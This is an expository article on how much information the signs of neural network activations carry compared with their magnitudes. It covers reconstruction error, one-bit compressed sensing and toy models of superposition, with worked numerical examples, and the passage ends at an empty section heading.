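# Information carried by the signs versus magnitudes of neural activations

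## Signs, magnitudes and four ways to measure what survives

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each object the photograph could show. Along the way, the network computes thousands of other numbers, each with a sign (positive or negative) and a magnitude (its distance from zero). Researchers have asked since at least 2014 how much is lost if one keeps only the signs. The question has more than one version, and the same network can do well on one and badly on another.

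### Units, layers and readouts

The basic component of a neural network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and passes the total, z, through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

Units that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer. The layer's hidden state is the vector that lists their activations for one input in order. Each layer's hidden state is the input to the next layer, and the last step, the readout, maps a hidden state to an answer. Most readouts score each possible answer by a weighted sum of the activations, with a separate list of weights for each answer, and output the answer with the highest score.

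Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two blocks. An attention block brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feedforward block consists of ordinary units. Each block computes an output from the running vector and adds that output back to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token that could come next. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the rescaling and multiplication together as the model's final readout.

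### Splitting a vector

Take a hidden state with four activations:

h = (0.9, −0.2, 1.6, −0.5)

The vector h = (0.9, −0.2, 1.6, −0.5) has sign code (+1, −1, +1, −1) and magnitudes (0.9, 0.2, 1.6, 0.5). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives back h exactly, so information is lost only when one of the lists is discarded.

The inputs for which a unit's z = 0 form a flat boundary (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three). The sign of z shows which side of the boundary an input is on, and the magnitude of z grows with the input's distance from it. Four units have four boundaries and allow at most 2⁴ = 16 sign codes, but the magnitudes can vary continuously within each code. The Hamming distance between two codes is the fraction of positions at which they differ. For example, (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1, −1) differ at one position in four, so their distance is 0.25.

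### What activation functions do to the sign

The boundary is defined in terms of z, but the hidden state contains the activation function's output. We can therefore read the side of the boundary from the hidden state only if the activation function preserves the sign of z. Four common activation functions behave as follows.

| Function | Formula | z = −2 | z = −0.5 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
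| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 1.95 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.24 | −0.19 | 0.31 | 1.76 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.96 | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) derives the first three functions as z·F(z), where F(z) is the probability that z exceeds a threshold drawn at random. If the threshold is always zero, this gives ReLU. Drawing it from the standard normal distribution gives GELU, and F is then Φ, the share of that distribution below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced GELU similarly in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, as the average result of multiplying the input by one with probability Φ(z) and by zero otherwise. Since F is a probability, multiplying by it can shrink z or set it to zero but cannot reverse its sign. For GELU and SiLU, F is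 never exactly zero, so a negative input always gives a negative output, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) states explicitly for SiLU. Tanh does not have this form, but it also preserves sign because it is zero at zero and increasing everywhere.

SiLU preserves less information about a negative input's magnitude than about its sign. As z decreases from zero, SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28 and then rises back towards zero, as *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. Inputs of −0.5 and −2.5 both give about −0.19, so one can tell from that activation that z was negative, but not whether it was slightly or strongly so.

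In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a function sign-preserving if its output has the same sign as its input for every nonzero input, and they count all four functions in the table as such. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is not sign-preserving because its output is always positive, but we can still take the sign of z before applying the function. Squaring is worse because z and −z give the same result, so the sign of z can't be recovered from the output.

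### The convention for zero

ReLU passes the test only if a convention assigns a sign to zero, because an inactive unit, one whose z is negative, outputs exactly zero. GELU, SiLU and tanh output exactly zero only at z = 0, which has probability zero when z varies continuously.

Göring and colleagues assign −1 to zero, so that −1 means "inactive" for a ReLU unit. Older work used 1 for an activation above zero and 0 for everything else. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) thresholded the hidden states of an image classifier this way in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, called the resulting pattern of ones and zeros the "neural code". The two conventions carry the same information, because doubling a 0/1 code and subtracting one gives the −1/+1 code. *Binarized Neural Networks*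 (2016), which describes networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, instead assigns +1 to zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so that rule would give every unit +1 for every input.

The choice also matters when a readout uses the code. An inactive ReLU unit adds nothing to any score, but coding it as −1 subtracts the unit's weight for each score from that score. This can be fixed by multiplying each sign by the unit's conditional mean magnitude, which is its average magnitude over the inputs on which it has that sign. That average is zero for an inactive ReLU unit, so the spurious contribution disappears.

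The residual stream is a sum of many outputs, so its coordinates can be positive or negative, and a coordinate's sign need not match that of any particular contribution. Many models normalise the vector before using it, which can change the signs. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the vector's mean from every coordinate, so a coordinate of 0.3 becomes negative if the mean is 0.45. A sign code from a LayerNorm model can therefore depend on whether the researcher took it before or after normalisation. The newer RMSNorm omits the subtraction and divides by a positive number, which preserves the signs. Both methods then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, and a negative weight would reverse that coordinate's sign for every input.

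### Four questions about survival

**Can the vector be rebuilt from its signs?** Signs carry no scale, so a reconstruction from signs alone has to supply one. The simplest choice is to give every coordinate the same magnitude, such as the average magnitude of the vector's coordinates. For h that average is 0.8, so the reconstruction is (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8). Relative error is the squared error divided by the squared length of the original. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means it is no better than a vector of zeros. Another measure, the cosine of the angle between the original and the reconstruction, ignores overall length. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here the relative error is 0.30 and the cosine is 0.84.

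**Can a fresh classifier find the answer in the signs?** The researcher ignores the network's readout, collects sign codes for examples with known answers, and fits a new classifier to them. The classifier can be very simple. Göring and colleagues found the stored codes nearest to a new one in Hamming distance and took the majority answer; Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear classifier. The researcher then measures accuracy on new examples, ideally comparing it with the full network's accuracy. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the signs, but not that the network uses it there, because the new classifier can rely on a unit to which the network's own readout gives no weight.

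**Does the network's own readout still give the same answer?** Without any new training, the researcher puts the sign-only reconstruction through the existing readout and counts how often the result agrees with the original output. A match counts even when both answers are wrong, so agreement is different from accuracy. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) apply a version of this test to language models. They set every magnitude in the final hidden state to one, apply the model's readout, and measure top-5 next-token accuracy, a looser criterion than matching the single best token.

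The same test can be run at earlier layers by applying the readout to any state of the residual stream as if it were the last. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) and *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) both apply the readout this way, but to hidden states with their magnitudes intact. An early state may give a poor prediction even with its magnitudes, so a fair test compares the signs with the full state from the same layer.

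**Does the network still work when someone alters signs or magnitudes during its computation?** The first three tests examine a vector that the network produced, without changing the computation. The fourth, an intervention, changes the vector partway through and runs the remaining layers on the altered version. Researchers then measure accuracy or the loss, a penalty that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. Göring and colleagues insist on this test because signs and magnitudes both result from the same weights and input, so either could be informative even if the later layers depend mostly on the other.

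Interventions are hard to interpret. Reversing a unit's sign leaves its magnitude unchanged, but changing a magnitude alters the sums in the next layer, and some of those sums will then change sign. To disturb only magnitudes, an experimenter has to hold the later signs fixed. The result then applies to a network with fixed signs and does not show whether the network would have produced those signs on its own.

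### Two measures in disagreement

An invented network with two possible answers shows how much the first and third measures can differ. The score for answer A is the third activation, and the score for answer B is the first activation minus the second. The first input produces the vector h from above, and the second produces one with a single very large entry.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
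| Hidden state | (0.9, −0.2, 1.6, −0.5) | (4.9, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) |
| Original scores | A 1.6, B 1.1 | A 0.1, B 5.0 |
| Sign-only reconstruction | (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8) | (1.3, −1.3, 1.3, −1.3) |
| Relative error | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Scores from the reconstruction | A 0.8, B 1.6 | A 1.3, B 2.6 |

The first reconstruction changes the answer from A to B even though it is much closer to the original than the second, which is poor but leaves the answer unchanged. This is possible because relative error counts every coordinate's error equally, while the readout depends only on particular combinations of coordinates. On the first input, the reconstruction halves the activation that supports A and quadruples the small second activation, which supports B. On the second input, B leads by so much that even a large distortion does not change the answer.

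Changing the overall scale would not help. Doubling all four magnitudes would change the relative error, but it would also double both scores, so the higher score would stay higher. A new classifier would not help either if it used only signs. The two inputs have the same sign code, so it would have to give them the same answer, whereas the original network distinguishes them by magnitude alone.

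### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions (superposition), so a single coordinate may not stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers therefore often train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find those directions, and they have to train a new one for each layer and each model.

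If signs suffice, features can be detected with much less computation. Nalagatla and colleagues define a feature as a set of coordinates with an expected sign for each, and score a hidden state by the fraction that match. Suppose a feature for "animal" covers 40 coordinates and a new token has the expected sign at 34 of them. Its score is 0.85, and one can see which six didn't match. Finding the feature also takes only counting. One picks the coordinates whose sign is usually the same for animal words and less often the same for the rest of the vocabulary. But such a detector is a new classifier, so its success would answer the second question but not the fourth. To show that the model itself relies on those signs, one would have to change them while it runs and see whether its output about animals changes.

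## How well signs alone reconstruct a vector

In the invented network above, each sign-only reconstruction kept the sign of every coordinate and replaced its magnitude with the average magnitude across the vector. No other single magnitude gives a smaller squared error. The short proof also gives a formula for the remaining error.

### The best single scale

Let x be a vector with n coordinates, and let the reconstruction be a·s, where s is a list of +1s and −1s and a is a positive number. Since every sᵢ² equals 1, the squared error is

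Σ(xᵢ − a·sᵢ)² = Σxᵢ² − 2a·Σxᵢsᵢ + n·a²

Only the middle term depends on s. The error is smallest when Σxᵢsᵢ is largest, which happens when every sᵢ has the sign of xᵢ, and the sum is then Σ|xᵢ|. What is left is a quadratic in a, and its lowest point is at a = Σ|xᵢ| / n, the mean absolute value. Putting that value back in and dividing by the squared length gives

relative error = 1 − (Σ|xᵢ|)² / (n · Σxᵢ²)

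*XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) derived the signs and the scale this way to replace the weights of an image classifier with signs. *DRIVE* (Vargaftik, Ben Basat and colleagues, 2021) derived the same scale and the error formula to compress the vectors that computers send one another when they train a network together.

The fraction in the formula is the squared cosine of the angle between x and its sign code, so with the best scale, the relative error and the cosine each determine the other. Two vectors that differ in a single coordinate illustrate the formula.

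| | (3, −1, 2, −2) | (30, −1, 2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of magnitudes | 8 | 35 |
| Sum of squares | 18 | 909 |
| Best scale | 2 | 8.75 |
| Reconstruction | (2, −2, 2, −2) | (8.75, −8.75, 8.75, −8.75) |
| Relative error | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Cosine | 0.94 | 0.58 |

The outlier raises the scale to 8.75, which is still far below 30, so the reconstruction loses most of the large coordinate. The same scale is far too large for the other three coordinates, which the reconstruction now approximates less accurately than zeros would.

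*One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) uses (Σ|xᵢ|)² / Σxᵢ² to measure "effective sparsity", roughly the number of coordinates that contribute substantially to a vector. It is never more than the number of non-zero coordinates. The first vector in the table has an effective sparsity of 3.6 and the second 1.3, out of a possible 4. Relative error equals 1 − (effective sparsity)/n, so it ranges from 0, when all magnitudes are equal, to 1 − 1/n, when only one coordinate is non-zero.

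Even in a wide vector, one large coordinate can cause a large reconstruction error. If 999 coordinates have magnitude 1 and one has magnitude 30, the relative error is 0.44, whereas it would be zero without the outlier. If the outlier grows to 100, the error rises to 0.89. Some real language models have coordinates this large.

### The error for typical distributions

If the coordinates of a vector are independent draws from one distribution, the relative error approaches 1 − (E|X|)² / E[X²] as n grows, where E is the average over the distribution. Since E[X²] − (E|X|)² is the variance of the magnitudes, this limit equals that variance divided by the mean square of the magnitudes. Signs therefore reconstruct a vector well to the extent that its magnitudes are alike.

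| Distribution of each coordinate | Mean magnitude | Mean square | Error from signs and one scale | Lower bound for any code with one bit per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian (the bell curve), standard deviation 1 | √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | 1 | 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The Gaussian row is the usual reference point. Anderson and Berg (2017), in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, express it as an angle. In high dimensions, a random Gaussian vector lies about 37° from its own sign code, whereas two unrelated random vectors lie about 90° apart. They then trained a small image classifier with binary weights and compared each weight vector with its signs. In the higher layers, the angles were consistently slightly above 37°. These were weights in a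 network trained to use their signs, so the result is little evidence of how close to Gaussian an ordinary network's activations are.

The expected error is smaller for a finite number of coordinates. Vargaftik and colleagues prove that it is exactly (1 − 2/π)(1 − 1/n) for any vector after a random rotation. Their result also shows that the error depends on the choice of axes. The formula also holds for independent Gaussian coordinates, since such a vector points in a uniformly random direction. The expected error is 0.27 with four coordinates and zero with one, because a sign and a scale determine a single number.

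The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the squared error of any code with a given number of bits, from Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression. For Gaussian coordinates, the bound at b bits per coordinate is 1/4ᵇ of the mean square, so one bit gives 0.25. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) report in *TurboQuant* that the error of their one-bit method, 0.36, is about 1.45 times this limit. The figures for uniform and Laplace coordinates come from the same kind of bound, though codes may not be able to reach them exactly. The uniform distribution's error equals the Gaussian limit only by coincidence.

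Signs miss the Gaussian limit of 0.25 because they encode each coordinate separately. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) gives 0.363380 as the smallest error for a one-bit code that treats Gaussian coordinates one at a time. This matches the error from signs, 1 − 2/π, to six places, so no other single bit about a Gaussian coordinate does better than its sign. To get closer to 0.25, an encoder would have to choose its bits based on many coordinates at once, and those bits would no longer be the coordinates' signs.

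### Choosing the scale

The mean absolute value of a vector's entries is the single scale that minimizes squared error when the vector is reconstructed from its signs. Experiments use several other scales, and the choice can change both the error and what the experiment shows.

The simplest option is to use no scale, so that every coordinate becomes +1 or −1. This gives a relative error of 0.33 instead of 0.11 for (3, −1, 2, −2), and an error of 14 for (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2), which points in the same direction. Relative error is therefore close to meaningless for unscaled signs, and the cosine, which is 0.94 in both cases, is the measure to report. Nalagatla and colleagues' next-token test sets every magnitude to one. The missing scale does not affect the result if the readout normalises the vector first, because normalisation removes any common scale.

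There are several sensible ways to choose the scale that sets each reconstructed vector's length. The least-squares scale makes the reconstruction of a wide Gaussian vector only 0.80 times as long as the original, because shortening it reduces the error when the direction is partly wrong. Matching the original length raises the relative error from 0.36 to 0.40. Vargaftik and colleagues also consider a third scale, the squared length divided by the sum of magnitudes, which makes the reconstruction correct on average over random rotations. This scale raises the relative error to 0.57, but it is useful when a server averages many compressed vectors, because the errors then cancel. All three reconstructions have the same direction, so differences of this size between experiments may reflect only the choice of scale.

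Another option is to scale each unit's sign by that unit's average magnitude over a data set. This works well for outlier units that are always large. Suppose the four units that produced (30, −1, 2, −2) have average magnitudes of 28, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1. The reconstruction is then (28, −1.2, 1.8, −2.1), and the relative error falls from 0.66 to 0.004. Separate scales would not help with a unit that is usually near 1 and occasionally jumps to 30.

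The conditional mean magnitude gives each unit two scales, one for each sign. The negative scale is zero for ReLU. Göring and colleagues note that for SiLU and GELU it is much smaller than the positive scale but not zero. For tanh the two scales are about equal in trained networks, so the second adds almost nothing.

These options differ in whether they let information about the input's magnitudes back in. They keep it out if two inputs with the same sign code always get the same reconstruction. A scale computed separately for each vector lets in one number's worth of magnitude information. For example, x and 2x have the same signs, but 2x gets a scale twice as large, and a readout could use the difference. Unscaled signs and signs scaled by averages over a data set keep this information out, because the reconstruction then depends only on the sign code. The averages must still come from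 inputs other than those being tested, and they must not be computed separately for each class, because the reconstruction would then contain information about the class label.

How much a scale adds to the signs depends on the network. Rastegari and colleagues used separate scales for a network's weights and for the inputs to each layer. *RedBit* (2023) reports that the input scales improved accuracy by less than 1%, and omits them. *XNOR-Net++* (2019) replaces both with a single factor learned in training, which doesn't have to be recomputed for each input. A missing scale therefore accounts for only a small part of the accuracy these networks lose when their activations are binary. *RedBit* reports accuracy of 56.8% with binary weights alone and 44.2% when the layers' inputs were also binary. Those networks were trained with binary values from the start, so the figures do not apply directly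 to signs read from an ordinary network.

### Why the conditional mean is best

Any prediction of an activation h from its sign consists of two numbers, a guess c₊ for when the sign is positive and a guess c₋ for when it is negative. Consider only the inputs on which the unit is positive. The average squared error over them splits into two parts:

E[(h − c₊)² | positive] = Var(h | positive) + (E[h | positive] − c₊)²

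The first part is the spread of the activations within the group, which does not depend on c₊. The second part is zero only when c₊ is the group's average, the conditional mean magnitude for the positive sign. By the same argument, the best value for the negative group is minus the conditional mean magnitude for that sign. Göring and colleagues prove the result in this form and add that the best choice is unique for any sign that occurs.

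The proof covers only squared error, not agreement with the network's readout, and only predictions of a unit's value from its own sign. If units tend to be large together, the signs of the other units also carry information about this unit's magnitude, so a predictor that used the whole sign code could do better.

A second scale also matters less to a new classifier than to the network's own readout. If positive activations are reconstructed as c₊ and negative ones as c₋, each reconstructed value is s(c₊ − c₋)/2 + (c₊ + c₋)/2, where s = ±1 is the sign. This is a multiple of the sign plus a constant. A linear classifier trained on raw ±1 codes can learn those multiples and constants, but the network's readout can't because its weights are fixed.

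Göring and colleagues show that, for any readout that is a weighted sum of activations, switching from one set of data-set averages to another shifts each score by an amount that depends only on the sign code. Inputs with the same code therefore shift by the same amount, so the choice of averages doesn't affect how much their scores vary around the reconstruction's score. This variation is the part of the score that only magnitudes can explain.

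### Error relative to what?

Relative error compares a reconstruction with a vector of zeros, which is a reasonable baseline when activations average zero, but ReLU outputs are never negative. Let z be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the activation be max(z, 0), a rectified Gaussian. The unit outputs zero half the time, and the conditional mean reconstructs those outputs perfectly. The other half of the time, the conditional mean is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and the squared error averages 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, so the average over all inputs is 0.18.

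The second moment (mean square) of this activation is 0.5, so the relative error is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36, exactly as for an ordinary Gaussian. The activation has a mean of about 0.40, so its variance is smaller, at 0.34. A reconstruction that ignored the input and always gave the mean would have a relative error of 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. The error when using the signs is 0.18 / 0.34 = 0.53 of the variance, so the signs account for 47% of the variation between inputs.

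The same example shows how poorly a single scale suits ReLU.

| Scale | Relative error, Gaussian units | Relative error, rectified Gaussian units |
|---|---|---|
| None (every magnitude is 1) | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| One per vector, in a wide layer of such units | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| One per unit | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Conditional mean magnitude | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The 0.68 in the middle rows equals the error of the constant guess, as it always will for a non-negative activation. With one scale, the squared error is the mean square minus the squared mean magnitude, which is the variance when no activation is negative. Coding inactive units as −0.4 instead of 0 cancels everything the signs contribute. For ReLU layers, then, a reconstruction with one scale is a poor test of how much information the signs carry, and the error needs to be reported alongside both the variance and the mean square.

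### Many signs taken together

Each sign helps estimate its own coordinate, but a layer's signs can also be combined to estimate the layer's input. Each unit's sign shows which side of a boundary the input is on, and a wide layer has many more boundaries than its input has dimensions.

Suppose two input vectors are at an angle θ, and a boundary passes through the origin in a random direction. The boundary cuts the plane containing both vectors in a line whose direction is uniformly random. The vectors get different signs exactly when this line falls between them. The line can point in any direction over a half-turn, π, and it separates the vectors over a range of θ, so the probability is θ/π. Vectors at a right angle get different signs for half of all random boundaries, and vectors 18° apart do so for a tenth.

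Hamming distance therefore measures the angle between two vectors. With 1,000 random boundaries, two vectors at 60° will differ on about 333 signs, give or take 15, which gives the angle to within about 3°. This is why computer scientists use random signs to find similar items quickly. Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* defines a hashing scheme (a way to give objects short codes) by the property that two objects receive the same value with a probability equal to their similarity. Signs of random projections have this property if similarity is defined as 1 − θ/π.

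The identity is exact for Gaussian weights because they make every boundary direction equally likely. With random weights of +1 and −1 it can fail badly, as Plan and Vershynin show with the vectors (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, ½, 0, …). Adding or subtracting half never changes the sign of the first term, so every such unit gives the two vectors the same sign, even though they are 27° apart and would differ on about 15% of Gaussian boundaries. *G-Net* (2025) bounds the departure from the identity for random ±1 weights. The bound shrinks when both vectors spread their length over many coordinates and stays large when a few coordinates dominate. Because its constant is 264, it guarantees little below several hundred thousand dimensions, although the true departure may be much smaller.

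If signs reveal the angle between any two vectors, enough signs should reveal the direction of a single vector. Recovering a vector's direction from signs is the problem of one-bit compressed sensing, which Boufounos and Baraniuk introduced in *1 bit compressive sensing*. Compressed sensing recovers a vector from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries, and the one-bit version keeps only the sign of each sum. The vector's length cannot be recovered, because x and 2x produce identical signs.

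Plan and Vershynin prove that the direction is recoverable by an efficient method. They search for the vector with the smallest sum of magnitudes among those that reproduce every observed sign, with one extra condition to rule out the zero vector. With m signs from Gaussian weights, and a vector of effective sparsity at most s, the error in direction is at most a constant times

( (s/m) · log(2n/s) · log(2n/m + 2m/n) )^(1/5)

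Effective sparsity never exceeds n, so setting s = n covers every vector, and the error still goes to zero as m grows. Because of the fifth root, the error bound shrinks very slowly, and halving it takes at least 32 times as many signs. Plan and Vershynin believe that the true rate is better. They also cite a result by Jacques and colleagues that no method can make the error fall faster than in proportion to s/m.

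A cruder method estimates the input's direction by adding the weight vectors of all units with sign +1 and subtracting those of all units with sign −1. Each signed weight vector has a small positive component along the input. These components add up over many units, while the components at right angles to the input tend to cancel. For m units with Gaussian weights and no biases, and an input of high dimension n, the tangent of the angle between the sum and the input is about √(πn / 2m).

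| Units per input dimension (m/n) | Angle between estimate and input | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 | 32° | 0.85 |
| 10 | 22° | 0.93 |
| 100 | 7° | 0.99 |

Göring and colleagues trained vision transformers with four feedforward units per residual stream coordinate, which corresponds to the second row. Better reconstruction methods would get closer to the original vector with the same signs.

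Even an untrained wide layer with random weights has a sign code that keeps nearly all of its input's direction, because the layer's boundaries divide the space of directions into small regions.

A successful classifier on a wide layer's signs needs an untrained layer of the same width, fed with the same input, as a control. Without it, one cannot tell whether the layer learned to put the answer into its signs or merely passed on a direction from which the answer was already readable. Signs at one layer can also hold information about magnitudes from the layer before. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same signs and differ only in magnitudes. A unit that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives −1 for the first vector and +1 for the second, so its sign records which magnitude was larger. Therefore, even if only the signs matter at one layer, the result may depend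 heavily on magnitudes one layer earlier.

Real layers differ from the theorem's setting, and their signs can carry either less or more information as a result. Training may align the boundaries so that moving the input in some directions crosses hardly any of them, and the signs then carry little information about those directions. Biases can restore information about the input's length, which is lost when signs are taken without them. A unit with a nonzero bias has a boundary that misses the origin, so lengthening the input can carry it across. *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016) shows that signs taken against random thresholds determine both direction and length, and *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) shows that even one threshold shared by all the measurements is enough to estimate length.

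With Gaussian weights and a shared threshold of 1, an input of length 1 exceeds the threshold on about 16% of units and an input of length 2 on about 31%, so the input's length can be estimated from the proportion of positive signs. This effect disappears when the biases are tiny compared with the weighted sums. There is also little length information to recover when the network normalises its vectors before the layer, because their lengths are then nearly the same.

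### Counting bits

The error formulas measure squared length, not shares of information. For Gaussian coordinates, the sign removes 64% of the squared error, but its share of the information is different under Shannon's measure.

A sign has two possible values, so it holds at most one bit, and it holds a full bit only when both values are equally likely. The sign of a ReLU unit holds 0.47 bits if the unit is active on 10% of inputs, and 0.08 bits if it is active on 1%. The signs of a layer of n units hold at most n bits in total, and fewer if the units tend to switch on together.

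A sign carries at most one bit, but the information in a magnitude grows without limit as it is measured more precisely. For a standard Gaussian activation, the magnitude holds about 4.4 bits when measured to the nearest 0.1, 7.7 bits to the nearest 0.01 and 11 bits to the nearest 0.001. Each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits. The sign's share of the total therefore falls from 19% at a precision of 0.1 to 8% at 0.001, and approaches zero as precision increases. The network doesn't determine which precision is the right one to use.

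The sign reduces squared error more than any other single bit. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* gives the lowest squared errors for a Gaussian coordinate at one to four bits.

| Bits per coordinate | Smallest error, one coordinate at a time | Reduction from the latest bit | Shannon limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.637 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.246 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.083 | 0.016 |
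| 4 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

The best two-bit code keeps the sign and adds one bit for whether the magnitude is above or below about 0.98. That bit removes two-thirds of the remaining error. Even very coarse magnitudes therefore improve reconstruction considerably, and an experiment that compares signs alone with full-precision values will not show how little magnitude information would close the gap.

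So "most of the information is in the signs" can be a claim about information relevant to a task, but not about information in general. If an image belongs to one of ten equally common classes, identifying its class takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, however many bits the hidden state contains. A wide layer has far more signs than it would need to encode those 3.3 bits. Whether the signs do encode them has to be tested, by comparing how much information about the class the signs carry with how much the full hidden state carries.

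Even when the signs carry as much information about a class as the full activations do, the magnitudes can carry some of the same information. ReLU is the extreme case. Its activations are never negative, so the magnitudes are the hidden state itself, and the positions of the zeros give the whole sign code. The signs in a ReLU layer can therefore reveal at most as much about a class as the magnitudes do.

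## Sign-only reconstruction in toy models of superposition

In a toy model, researchers can check whether the signs preserve every feature because they choose the features themselves, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features behind a real network's hidden states. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a toy model to test whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and later work on sign codes reuses that model.

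### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. The input here is a list of n features. Each feature is zero on most inputs, and when it is active its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Let s be the probability that a feature is active. (Elhage and colleagues give the probability that it is zero, which is 1 − s.)

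The model squeezes the list x through a hidden state h with only d dimensions, where d is much smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature's direction is a column of d weights in W. The hidden state h is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To decode, the model computes a score for each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's column. It then adds a bias to each score and applies the ReLU.

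Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Elhage and colleagues set the importance to 0.7ⁱ for 20 features in five dimensions, so each feature counts 70% as much as the one before it. They used 0.9ⁱ for 80 features in 20 dimensions.

Without the ReLU, the model learns the d most important features and drops the rest. It does the same with the ReLU if the features are always active. As features become active less often, the model stores extra ones along directions that are not at right angles, which is superposition. At first, these features are stored in opposed pairs, where one feature's column is the negative of the other's. Other arrangements appear as the model stores more features.

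Superposition causes interference because an active feature also raises the scores of features whose columns point partly the same way. If features are rarely active, any given two are seldom active together, and a negative bias followed by the ReLU removes small false scores.

### Five features and four sign codes

When features are rarely active, the model can fit five of them into two dimensions. Suppose the five columns have length 1 and are spaced 72° apart, with feature 1 at 9° from the horizontal axis. The table shows the hidden state when one feature is active at full strength. The table's last column gives the signs multiplied by the average magnitude of the two coordinates.

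| Feature | Angle | Hidden state | Sign code | Sign-only reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9° | (0.99, 0.16) | (+1, +1) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| 2 | 81° | (0.16, 0.99) | (+1, +1) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| 3 | 153° | (−0.89, 0.45) | (−1, +1) | (−0.67, 0.67) |
| 4 | 225° | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−1, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 5 | 297° | (0.45, −0.89) | (+1, −1) | (0.67, −0.67) |

When feature 1 is active, the full hidden state gives the five features scores of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU then leave 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. (With longer columns and a larger bias, the 0.69 would become 1.)

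Two coordinates allow only four sign codes, so at least two of the five features must share one. Here features 1 and 2 share a code. Their hidden states also have the same average magnitude, so the scale doesn't distinguish them and their sign-only reconstructions are identical. The decoder outputs 0.35 for both features whichever one was active. The two hidden states differ only in which coordinate is larger, and the signs don't record that. Rotating the five columns changes which two features share a code but cannot give all five different codes.

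In an opposed pair, two features have columns +1 and −1 on a single axis. If only one is active at a time, the sign shows which one it is and the magnitude shows how strong it is. Using only the sign and guessing a strength of ½ for the active feature gives an average squared error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for always outputting zero. The sign alone therefore removes three-quarters of the squared error.

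### The same model, rotated

In two dimensions, two opposed pairs of features can each lie along their own axis. If a feature on the horizontal axis has strength 0.8, the hidden state is (0.8, 0). Coding the zero as −1 and using the average magnitude for both coordinates gives (0.4, −0.4), a relative squared error of 0.5. The decoder would output the right feature at half strength and a false feature on the vertical axis.

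If all four columns are rotated by 45°, the same input gives (0.57, 0.57), which can be reconstructed exactly from its signs and one scale. The rotation doesn't change the full model's outputs, because its scores depend only on the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. Elhage and colleagues call a basis non-privileged when nothing in the architecture singles out its axes. The toy model's hidden state has a non-privileged basis because the model applies no activation function to h.

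The quality of sign-only reconstruction therefore depends partly on a rotation that the training objective does not determine. A single training run could produce a rotation that helps or hurts reconstruction, so an average over many runs would be more reliable.

### Detecting features from signs

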